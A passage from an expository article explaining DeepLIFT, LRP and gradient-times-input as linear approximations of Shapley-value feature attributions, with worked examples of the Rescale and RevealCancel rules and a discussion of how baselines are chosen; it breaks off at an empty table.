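# DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient-times-input as linear approximations of Shapley values

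## Attributing a network's output to its inputs

A feature attribution divides one of a model's predictions among its inputs. Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant's risk of default from income, age and number of open accounts. An attribution for that applicant is a list of three signed numbers showing how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The next applicant gets a different list, because an attribution describes a single prediction, not the whole model.

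DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and gradient-times-input compute attributions for a neural network in a single backward pass from its output to its inputs, so they are fast even for an image with many thousands of pixels. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, has a clearer justification, but the time needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of features. Researchers now interpret the three faster methods as approximations of the Shapley value, whose accuracy depends on the operations the network performs between input and output.

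### Units, weights and baselines

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by weights w₁, …, wₙ and adds a constant b, called the bias, to get z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. It then outputs h(z), where h is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for h is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear function, any number of layers would reduce to one weighted sum plus a constant, which would be easy to attribute to the inputs.

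Measuring a feature's contribution requires knowing what the network would output without it, but a network built for a fixed number of inputs cannot run with one missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) reviews some older methods that retrain the model on every subset of the features, so their results describe a family of models rather than the one being explained. Methods more usually keep the network unchanged and replace the feature's value with a stand-in. The baseline, or reference, is the input that supplies these stand-ins, and its values represent absent features. A mixed input takes some features from the actual input and the rest from the baseline, and the network can process it like any other input. Attributions then explain the change in output from the baseline to the actual input.

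The network does not determine the baseline, so the user has to choose one. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the main DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they use an image of all zeros because that is the digits' background. For DNA, they use either the expected background frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over the copies.

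An all-zeros baseline is a common default, but the attributions it gives can depend on how the data are coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model with gender among its features. If the data code male as 0, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0. If they code male as 1, and the model's weights change to match, it receives −10 for the same man and the same prediction. In images, a pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, showed this on a network that classifies small photographs. Dark pixels received very little attribution with an all-black baseline, even where they plainly mattered to the picture, but received a good deal when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. A recent survey, *Local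 Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report the baseline along with the result.

### The baseline Shapley value

Given a baseline, we can compute a feature's Shapley value by starting with every feature at its baseline value, switching the features to their actual values one at a time, and recording how much the output changes when the feature in question switches. This change usually depends on which other features have already switched, so we average it over every possible order. The average is called the feature's baseline Shapley value, a name that comes from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019).

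For the formula, write x for the actual input, x′ for the baseline, and v(S) for the network's output on the mixed input that takes the features in the set S from x and all others from x′. With n features, the baseline Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and s is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the effect of switching feature i when exactly the features in S have switched already. The first is the share of orders in which that situation arises: the s features before i can come in s! orders, the n − s − 1 features after it in (n − s − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all.

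Every order starts at the baseline output f(x′) and ends at the actual output f(x), so the changes in output along it add up to f(x) − f(x′). The inputs' average changes across orders therefore have the same sum. This property is called efficiency, but it is also known as summation-to-delta in the DeepLIFT papers, completeness in work on gradients, and local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper.

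Many rules satisfy efficiency, including one that gives the whole difference to the first feature. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule, the Shapley value, also satisfies three further conditions: features that play interchangeable roles get equal shares, a feature that never changes v gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each. But this rule is unique only for a given v, and v depends on how one represents absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the same prediction can therefore have many different Shapley values.

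### A worked example

Take a network with a single unit, weights 1, 1 and −1, and no bias:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃).

Let the actual input be (2, 1, 2) and the baseline be (0, 0, 0). The network outputs 1 on the actual input and 0 on the baseline, so the difference to divide among the three features is 1. Taking each feature's value from either the actual input or the baseline gives eight possible inputs.

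| Features at their actual value | Mixed input | Sum before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | (0, 0, 2) | −2 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| x₁, x₃ | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃ | (0, 1, 2) | −1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

Three features can switch in six orders. Reading the outputs off the table gives the movement at each switch.

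| Order of switching | Change at x₁ | Change at x₂ | Change at x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4/3 | 5/6 | −7/6 |

The Shapley values are 4/3, 5/6 and −7/6, and they sum to 1, as efficiency requires. The formula gives the same values without listing the orderings. For x₁, the sets S are the empty set, {x₂}, {x₃} and {x₂, x₃}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The weighted sum is (1/3)·2 + (1/6)·2 + (1/6)·0 + (1/3)·1 = 4/3.

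The rows differ because of the ReLU. When x₃ switches first, the sum inside the unit drops to −2 but the output stays at 0, so x₃'s contribution is 0. The next feature to switch then changes the output only if it raises the sum above 0. In the fifth row, x₁ raises the sum from −2 to 0, so its contribution is also 0.

The same table shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline. With the same network and input but a baseline of (0, 0, 2), x₃ already has its actual value, so its attribution changes from strongly negative to 0. The baseline output is still 0, so the difference to explain is still 1. Neither x₁ nor x₂ can raise the output alone, but together they raise it to 1, so each gets 1/2.

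### Absence as an average over data

We can also represent "absent" features by averaging over data instead of using one fixed input. The interventional version holds the present features at their actual values and fills in the others from randomly drawn data points Z, whether or not the combination is plausible, so v(S) is the mean of f(x_S, Z_rest). The observational, or conditional, version averages only over data that match the actual input on the present features, so v(S) is the mean of f(Z) given that Z_S = x_S. The two agree if the features are independent but generally differ otherwise. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality that had no access to body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional Shapley value of zero but a nonzero observational value, because it correlates with features the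 model did use. They argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what moves the bank's model, and in their tests on loan data the interventional ranking identified the features whose change lowered the predicted risk most. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response can benefit from spreading credit over correlated genes. In an experiment with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the observational ranking recovered more of the causal genes than the interventional ranking did. Interventional values are averages of baseline Shapley values over many baselines, so it helps to understand the single-baseline version first.

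### The cost of exactness

The worked example took eight evaluations of the network. With n features, it takes up to 2ⁿ evaluations, one for each mixed input, though a feature that already equals its baseline value adds none. Twenty features can require just over a million evaluations, and Sarpong and Commey regard anything beyond that as generally infeasible. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so it can require up to 2⁷⁸⁴ evaluations, or about 10²³⁶.

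For decision trees and linear regression, some algorithms avoid the enumeration and compute exact baseline Shapley values in polynomial time. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is intractable (NP-hard or comparably hard) for several kinds of neural network, even for the baseline version, the simplest it studies. A fast exact method for networks in general therefore almost certainly doesn't exist.

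Averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand randomly sampled feature orders estimates the Shapley values correctly in expectation, but the result varies slightly between runs. A single order through 784 pixels takes 785 evaluations of the network. The backward methods need only a handful of passes, however many features there are, and give the same answer every time, which is why people accept their errors.

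### The linear case and the choice of a slope

For one class of models the whole difficulty disappears. Let f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Switching feature i from x′ᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), whatever values the other features have at that moment, because their terms are the same before and after the switch and cancel. Every order gives the same movement, so the average is that movement too:

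φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

In a linear model, the baseline Shapley value of feature i is its weight times its difference from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Computing the values for all n features takes n multiplications and doesn't require running the model on inputs that mix features of x and x′. The interventional Shapley value has the same form, with the feature's mean in the data in place of x′ᵢ.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a small example to distinguish an input's weight from its attribution. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the predicted total and the second contributes $10,000, relative to a baseline of zero. The weights, 1.05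 and 10, rank the investments in the opposite order because they indicate where the next dollar should go.

A network with nonlinear units has no single weight from a feature to the output, but dividing a feature's attribution by its difference from the baseline gives an equivalent slope. In the worked example, the Shapley values 4/3, 5/6 and −7/6 correspond to slopes of 2/3, 5/6 and −7/12, while the weights going into the unit are 1, 1 and −1. The fast methods instead start by assigning a slope to each nonlinear unit. They then treat the network as linear with those slopes and multiply the overall slope for each feature by its difference from the baseline. Gradient-times-input uses each unit's slope at the actual input, with zero as an implicit baseline. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input between the baseline and the actual input.

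Each of these methods amounts to a choice of slopes. In a linear network the slopes are the weights, so with a common baseline all the methods return wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is the exact Shapley value. The worked example shows that a single ReLU can break this agreement. Giving that unit one slope m yields attributions of 2m, m and −2m. No single m reproduces the Shapley values, because matching them would require m to be 2/3 for the first input, 5/6 for the second and 7/12 for the third.

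### How the methods came about

The methods were not originally designed as approximations. LRP came first. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it in July 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, to show which pixels of an image had led a classifier to its decision. LRP assigns the output value to the output unit as its "relevance" and passes it down layer by layer, keeping the total the same at each layer. The paper defines LRP as a set of constraints, without reference to a baseline or Shapley values, rather than as one algorithm, so a number of different rules count as LRP.

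The preprint *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) then introduced DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input. Part of the motivation was that a ReLU that outputs zero has a gradient of zero, even though the fact that it is off may be informative. The preprint also argued that LRP, with piecewise linear units and the bias terms included, reduces to gradient-times-input and so has the same flaw. The fuller 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, and presented it as a better approximation of Shapley values.

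In their 2017 SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee grouped DeepLIFT and LRP with several Shapley-based methods, all of which explain a prediction as a constant plus one term for each feature present. They observed that DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values on the assumption that the features are independent and the network is linear. They also proposed a variant, DeepSHAP, that builds Shapley values into DeepLIFT's backward pass.

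Ancona and colleagues supplied the common notation in a 2018 ICLR paper. They proved that epsilon-LRP (one standard form of LRP) and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule are both backpropagation with the derivative of each nonlinearity replaced by another slope, and that the two differ from gradient-times-input only in that slope and in the baseline they subtract.

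## Multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT finds its slopes by comparing two runs of the network, one on the baseline and one on the actual input. If a unit has activation a⁰ on the baseline and a on the actual input, its difference-from-reference is Δa = a − a⁰. The user only has to choose the baseline input, because running it through the network determines the reference activation of every hidden unit.

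### Contributions and multipliers

Let t be a unit whose activation we want to explain, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the units that feed into it. DeepLIFT gives each xᵢ a contribution C(xᵢ, t), the part of Δt that it attributes to Δxᵢ, and requires that

C(x₁, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt.

This is the efficiency property again, applied to a single unit inside the network. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change in the input:

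m(xᵢ, t) = C(xᵢ, t) / Δxᵢ.

A partial derivative is also a change in output divided by a change in input, but over an infinitely small step. Suppose t = x², with x = 1 at the baseline and x = 3 at the actual input. The derivative is 2 at the baseline and 6 at the actual input, and the multiplier is (9 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 4. Multiplied by Δx = 2, the two derivatives give 4 and 12, while the multiplier gives 8, the true change in t.

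The analogy is looser with several inputs. A function determines all of its partial derivatives, but the efficiency requirement fixes only the sum of the contributions. DeepLIFT therefore needs a rule for dividing that sum at each kind of operation, and a way to combine the rules across layers.

### The chain rule for multipliers

Suppose units x₁, …, xₙ feed a hidden layer y₁, …, yₖ, which in turn feeds z. DeepLIFT combines the multipliers of the two layers as calculus combines derivatives:

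m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z).

The chain rule for multipliers is a definition, not a theorem as it is for derivatives. The 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues derives it from an assumption about inheritance. If xᵢ accounts for a third of the change in yⱼ, it inherits a third of whatever yⱼ contributes to z. In symbols, C(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ [C(xᵢ, yⱼ)/Δyⱼ] · C(yⱼ, z). Replacing each contribution with a multiplier times a difference cancels Δyⱼ, and dividing by Δxᵢ leaves the chain rule. The cancellation also helps in practice, since Δyⱼ can be close to zero.

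The chain rule preserves efficiency. Assume that the contributions of the xᵢ to each yⱼ sum to Δyⱼ, and that the contributions of the yⱼ to z sum to Δz. Then

Σᵢ m(xᵢ, z) Δxᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) m(yⱼ, z) Δxᵢ
= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) [Σᵢ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) Δxᵢ]
= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) Δyⱼ
= Δz.

The first line applies the chain rule, and the second reorders the sum. The last two use the two assumptions in turn. Repeating the argument one layer at a time extends the property from the output back to the input features. The property also holds at every layer in between, as Chen and colleagues prove by the same induction in their 2021 paper, so we can stop the backward pass at a hidden layer and get attributions for its units.

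In many networks, layers branch and rejoin, so one unit's output may go to several later places. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, adapt DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier with this structure. Their proof of efficiency adds the condition that the backward pass must sum the multipliers from all the places a unit feeds before going further back, so that it counts each path once. They checked the sums at 138 points inside the smaller of two VMamba networks, and the largest relative error was 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

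The proof holds however a rule divides a change among a unit's inputs, as long as the shares add up to that change. It holds even if the division in some layer is a poor one.

### The Linear rule and the Rescale rule

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, including convolutional layers. If y = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, then Δy = w₁Δx₁ + … + wₙΔxₙ, because the bias b is the same in both runs and cancels. The multiplier of xᵢ is its weight wᵢ, and its contribution is wᵢΔxᵢ, which is also its Shapley value in the linear case.

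The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of one input, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid. Let y = h(z). With a single input there is nothing to divide, so efficiency forces C(z, y) = Δy, and the multiplier is

m(z, y) = Δy / Δz = [h(z) − h(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰).

For a ReLU, this ratio equals the fraction of the interval between z⁰ and z that lies above zero. It is 1 if both ends are positive and 0 if both are negative. If the input goes from −1 to 3, the output goes from 0 to 3 and the multiplier is 3/4. The derivative of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, and it is 0 whenever the unit is off. The Rescale multiplier stays above zero if the unit was on at the baseline, which is how DeepLIFT handles saturation.

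The ratio becomes 0/0 when z equals z⁰. As z approaches z⁰, the ratio tends to the derivative h′(z⁰), so Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative when z is close to z⁰. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, switches to the derivative when |Δz| is below 10⁻¹⁰. The genomics library tangermeme does so below 10⁻⁶, according to the code in its *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*. Chen, Lundberg and Lee's 2021 version of the method, which chains whole models together, instead sets the quotient to 0 if a difference between two models in the chain is exactly zero.

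Both conventions preserve efficiency, but they can give different attributions. With a bias of 1 added, the unit in the running example computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + 1). For the input (2, 0, 2) and an all-zeros baseline, the changes in x₁ and x₃ cancel, so the sum before the ReLU is 1 in both cases. Using the derivative, which is 1, as the multiplier gives attributions of 2, 0 and −2, while using 0 makes all three attributions 0. The exact Shapley values are 3/2, 0 and −3/2, so the derivative comes much closer here.

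A mistake in this special case is hard to detect. Kakati and Puhan deliberately put a wrong derivative into their code for units whose input had not changed. Every sum was still correct, because such units contribute nothing to the total. They exposed the mistake with a second test, in which they moved the baseline very close to the actual input. The multipliers should then have matched the network's ordinary gradient, but they did not.

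### The algorithm

To explain one output of a network with the Linear and Rescale rules:

1. Run the network on the baseline and store the input z⁰ and output y⁰ of every nonlinear unit.
2. Run it on the actual input and store z and y for the same units.
3. Give the output a multiplier of 1 and work backward. At a nonlinear unit, multiply by (y − y⁰)/(z − z⁰), or by the derivative if the denominator is too small. At a linear layer, multiply by the connecting weights and add up the results for each input.
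4. Multiply each feature's multiplier by its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

The third step is ordinary backpropagation with a different slope at each nonlinear unit, so existing software needs little change. Captum combines the first two steps by stacking the baseline and the actual input into one batch. PyTorch then backpropagates as usual, except that Captum overrides the slope at the nonlinear layers.

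A network with two hidden units shows how the paths add up. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃),
h₂ = ReLU(2x₂ + x₃ − 1),
output = h₁ + 2h₂,

with the input (2, 1, 2) and an all-zeros baseline.

| Unit | Sum at baseline | Sum at input | Output at baseline | Output at input | Rescale multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3/4 |

Working backward from the output, we get a multiplier of 1 × 1 = 1 at the weighted sum of h₁ and 2 × 3/4 = 3/2 at the weighted sum of h₂. x₁ feeds only h₁, so its multiplier is 1. For x₂ we get 1 × 1 + 3/2 × 2 = 4, and for x₃ we get 1 × (−1) + 3/2 × 1 = 1/2. Multiplying by the input differences 2, 1 and 2 gives attributions of 2, 4 and 1. They sum to 7, which is the difference between the network's output on this input (7) and its output on the baseline (0).

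Explaining each output takes a separate backward pass, which covers all the features at once. By comparison, tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* describes a common genomics method that tests every possible one-letter change to a DNA sequence. Each position has three alternative letters, so a 2,000-letter sequence requires 6,000 runs of the network.

Checking efficiency also tests the software. The usual implementations keep a list of nonlinear operations and treat everything else as linear, so an operation missing from the list keeps its ordinary gradient. tangermeme demonstrates this on a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. With one nonlinear operation missing from the list, the sum of the attributions differed from the true change in output by 0.66 to 1.40, depending on the reference sequence. Adding the operation to the list reduced the gap to around 10⁻⁷.

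### Where the approximation enters

The Rescale multiplier is exact for the nonlinear function it describes, so the error must come from somewhere else. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, locate it by looking at a weighted sum z and the nonlinearity y = h(z) together. If z is the only player in the game, its Shapley value is the whole change Δy, and this part is exact. The rule then shares Δy among the unit's inputs in proportion to their weighted changes:

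C(xᵢ, y) = Δy · wᵢΔxᵢ / (w₁Δx₁ + … + wₙΔxₙ).

This sharing is the approximation. Chen and colleagues accept it because it needs only about one backward pass and guarantees efficiency.

Chen and colleagues (2021) place the Rescale rule at one end of a scale defined by k, the number of groups into which a unit's inputs are split. For a given k, we can compute the groups' Shapley values exactly, then divide each group's value among its inputs in proportion to their weighted changes. The Rescale rule uses one group, and the RevealCancel rule uses two. Giving each input its own group would make the unit's Shapley values exact, but they note that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

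In the running example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), the sum rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input (2, 1, 2). The output also rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. Multiplying it by each input's weight and difference from the baseline gives attributions of 2, 1 and −2.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale rule | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Exact Shapley value | 4/3 | 5/6 | −7/6 | 1 |
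| Error | +2/3 | +1/6 | −5/6 | 0 |

The signs and the total are right, but the rule exaggerates how much x₁ raises the output and how much x₃ lowers it. It also assigns x₁ and x₃ equally strong effects, although the effect of x₁ is stronger.

A multiplier of 1 amounts to removing the ReLU, which leaves the sum x₁ + x₂ − x₃. The exact Shapley values of this sum are 2, 1 and −2. The sum and the ReLU agree on six of the eight mixed inputs. They differ on the two where x₃ has its actual value and x₁ does not, because the sum is −2 or −1 there and the ReLU outputs 0. Three of the six orders of switching pass through one of those inputs. In the other three, x₁ switches before x₃ and the changes in output are 2, 1 and −2, which the Rescale rule in effect applies to all six orders.

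It does so because no step of the algorithm computes what the unit would output with only some of its inputs switched. The multiplier depends only on the function's two endpoints, so any nonlinearity with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 would give the same attributions in this example. If the unit cubed its sum, the exact Shapley values would be 9, 5 and −13, but the Rescale rule would still return 2, 1 and −2. If the unit squared its sum, the rule would match the Shapley values exactly. The expanded square contains only single-feature terms and products of two features, and splitting each product equally gives the same shares as dividing the output in proportion to each feature's contribution to the sum.

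The rule is also exact for a unit whose changing inputs all have the same weighted change, since those inputs are interchangeable and their Shapley values are equal. In the two-unit network above, x₂ and x₃ each add 2 to the sum inside h₂, so the Rescale rule divides the change in h₂ correctly, and all of the error comes from h₁. For the whole network, the rule gives 2, 4 and 1, while the exact values are 4/3, 23/6 and 11/6.

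### Choosing a reference

Changing the reference changes the multipliers as well as the input differences. If the baseline in the running example is (0, 0, 2), the sum rises from −2 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3 instead of 1. The attributions become 2/3, 1/3 and 0, while the exact Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With the all-zeros baseline, the attributions explain the difference between the actual output and the output when all three features are 0. With the second baseline, they explain what x₁ and x₂ add when x₃ is already 2.

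The same shift occurs in real data. Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper explains a prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man, averaging the attributions over many baselines. Compared with the general population, which includes many younger people and women, his age and sex dominate the explanation. Compared with other older men, sex no longer contributes, age matters less, and his physical activity matters much more because he is more active than most men his age. The first comparison is suited to studying mortality across a population, but a doctor advising this patient would learn more from the second.

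With a blank reference for handwritten digits, DeepLIFT explains how the network's output depends on the ink and gives the background no credit. But missing ink can also matter, as when the empty centre of a 0 helps to identify it. Chen and colleagues point out that we can't detect this with a blank baseline but can with a set of varied images.

In DNA, the meaning of "absent" is less obvious. Networks usually represent each position with four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. An input of all zeros has no letter at any position. Shrikumar and colleagues instead use a reference of background frequencies, with 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 at every position. If the letter is A, the differences from this reference are 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. In a linear model, the position's total attribution is then the weight for A minus the average of the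 four weights, weighted by background frequency. With an all-zeros reference, it would be the weight for A alone, even if all four letters had the same weight, so that the choice of letter made no difference.

The 2016 preprint uses all zeros as the reference for DNA, but first takes the average of the four weights at each position in the first layer, subtracts it from each of them and adds it to the bias. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged. An all-zeros input then produces the average activation over the four letters, so it acts as a reference in which all four are equally likely.

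Shuffled copies of the sequence have become a common choice of reference. In tangermeme, the default shuffle preserves the counts of adjacent letter pairs but breaks up motifs, the short patterns that proteins recognise. The attributions then explain what the order of the letters adds to the prediction. One shuffled copy is not enough, because it will match the original at some positions by chance, and each match gets an attribution of zero. The tutorial shows this by inserting the same motif twice into a random sequence. With one shuffle, several letters of the second motif get zero, but with more shuffles the attributions for the two motifs become similar. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* averages over 20 shuffled copies. An all-zeros reference is also still used, for example in *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune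 regulatory variants*, which treats it as a sequence of unknown letters.

Attributions can be very sensitive to this choice even when the total to be explained hardly changes. Kakati and Puhan compared several references on 1,000 photographs, using their extension of DeepLIFT. The average change in output was 8.94 for a uniform mean-colour image, 8.93 for black and 8.98 for white. But the rank correlation with the mean-colour attributions was only 0.11 for black and 0.22 for white, where 1 means identical pixel rankings. The closest match, an average over four images of random noise, reached 0.39.

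All of these references satisfied efficiency, so checking efficiency can catch programming errors but cannot help choose among the references. Knowledge of the subject can rule some out. For network traffic data, *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps the Rescale rule and changes only the reference, using an observed example instead of a vector of zeros. In genomics, tangermeme's tutorial expresses doubt that anyone knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate them.

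## The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule gives all the inputs to a unit the same multiplier, even if some raise the unit's sum and others lower it. This is the rule's main source of error, and a better reference does not remove it. The RevealCancel rule uses one multiplier for the inputs that raise the sum and another for those that lower it.

### The minimum of two inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues motivate the rule with a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers using a single ReLU:

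min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂).

If i₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs the excess i₁ − i₂, and subtracting it from i₁ leaves i₂. If i₂ is larger, the ReLU outputs 0 and i₁ remains.

Let i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. The sum inside the ReLU rises from 0 to 2 and so does the ReLU's output, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. i₁ has a direct path to the output with multiplier 1 and a path through the ReLU with multiplier −1. These cancel, so i₁ gets 0. The only path from i₂ runs through the ReLU and has multiplier (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1, so i₂ gets 3. If the values are swapped, so that i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 5, the sum falls to −2, the ReLU's output stays at 0 and its multiplier is 0. Then i₁ gets 3 through the direct path and i₂ gets 0, so the smaller input again receives the entire attribution.

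The exact Shapley values are 3/2 each. The minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have switched, so the second input to switch gets credit for the whole change, and each input is second in half of the orders.

The Rescale attributions are also unstable. With i₂ fixed at 3, raising i₁ from 2.9 to 3.1 changes the output by only 0.1, but the attribution to i₁ falls from 2.9 to 0 and the attribution to i₂ rises from 0 to 3. Gradient-times-input behaves the same way here. So does integrated gradients, a slower method that averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, because the smaller of i₁ and i₂ stays smaller along the whole line.

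Efficiency holds in all these cases, and some stricter requirements also allow them. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) divide a network's output into the independent effects of single inputs and the interaction effects of several inputs together. They propose that an input should receive all of its own independent effect, that an interaction effect should go only to the inputs involved in it, and that those inputs should receive all of it. They find that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule satisfies all three principles. In the minimum network, the whole output of 3 is an interaction between i₁ and i₂, so the principles allow all of it to go to i₂. Equal halves require Shapley's condition that features with interchangeable roles receive equal shares.

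### Two multipliers for one unit

Consider a unit with weighted sum z and output y = h(z), and let z⁰ be the sum at the baseline. Write Δz⁺ for the total of all the positive weighted changes wᵢΔxᵢ and Δz⁻ for the total of all the negative ones, so that Δz = Δz⁺ + Δz⁻. RevealCancel divides the change in output into two parts:

Δy⁺ = ½ [h(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − h(z⁰)] + ½ [h(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − h(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [h(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − h(z⁰)] + ½ [h(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − h(z⁰ + Δz⁺)].

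The multipliers are m⁺ = Δy⁺/Δz⁺ for inputs that raise the sum and m⁻ = Δy⁻/Δz⁻ for inputs that lower it.

Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a game with two players, Δz⁺ and Δz⁻. Two players can switch in only two orders, each with weight ½. The first bracket in Δy⁺ is the effect of the positive changes when they come first, and the second is their effect when they come after the negative changes. Adding the two formulas cancels the intermediate terms and leaves h(z) − h(z⁰), so the rule satisfies efficiency.

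For i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, the ReLU has Δz⁺ = 5 and Δz⁻ = −3, which gives

Δy⁺ = ½ (5 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 7/2
Δy⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 5) = −3/2.

The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so the attribution of i₁ is 5 − 7/2 = 3/2. The attribution of i₂ is also 3/2. The same calculation for any i₁ > i₂ ≥ 0 gives Δy⁺ = i₁ − i₂/2 and Δy⁻ = −i₂/2, so each input gets i₂/2. If i₂ is larger, the two parts are i₁/2 and −i₁/2, and each input gets i₁/2. RevealCancel always assigns half the minimum to each input, which is the exact Shapley value.

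### The Linear rule with two parts

In a network with several layers, the inputs to a unit are often hidden units whose changes have both a positive and a negative part. The Linear rule assigns both parts of an input's change to the positive part of the unit's change if the input's net weighted change, wᵢΔxᵢ, is positive, and to the negative part if it is negative.

| Net weighted change of xᵢ | Multiplier to Δz⁺ | Multiplier to Δz⁻ |
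|---|---|---|
| Positive | wᵢ | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | wᵢ |
| Zero | wᵢ/2 | wᵢ/2 |

The last row is needed because a hidden unit's output can stay the same when its positive and negative parts cancel. This happens in the minimum network when i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 5. The ReLU outputs 0 on both the baseline and the actual input, but its two parts are 3/2 and −3/2. If we set its multipliers to the output to zero, the attributions still sum correctly, but they return to 3 and 0, as under the Rescale rule. The half-weights keep both parts, so each input gets 3/2. They add up to the full weight of −1 here because both parts of the final output have multiplier 1.

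With RevealCancel, the backward pass uses two multipliers for each weighted sum, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. At a linear layer, it multiplies the weight from an input to a unit by the one that matches the sign of that input's weighted change, or by their average if the change is zero. The multiplier for the positive part can therefore apply to an input at one unit, and the multiplier for the negative part to the same input at another. With the Rescale rule, the two multipliers are always equal, so the choice between them makes no difference.

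### The running example

For f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), the input (2, 1, 2) and an all-zeros baseline, the positive changes add up to 3 and the negative change is −2. The rule gives

Δy⁺ = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 2, so m⁺ = 2/3
Δy⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 3) = −1, so m⁻ = 1/2.

Multiplying by the weighted changes gives attributions of 4/3, 2/3 and −1.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
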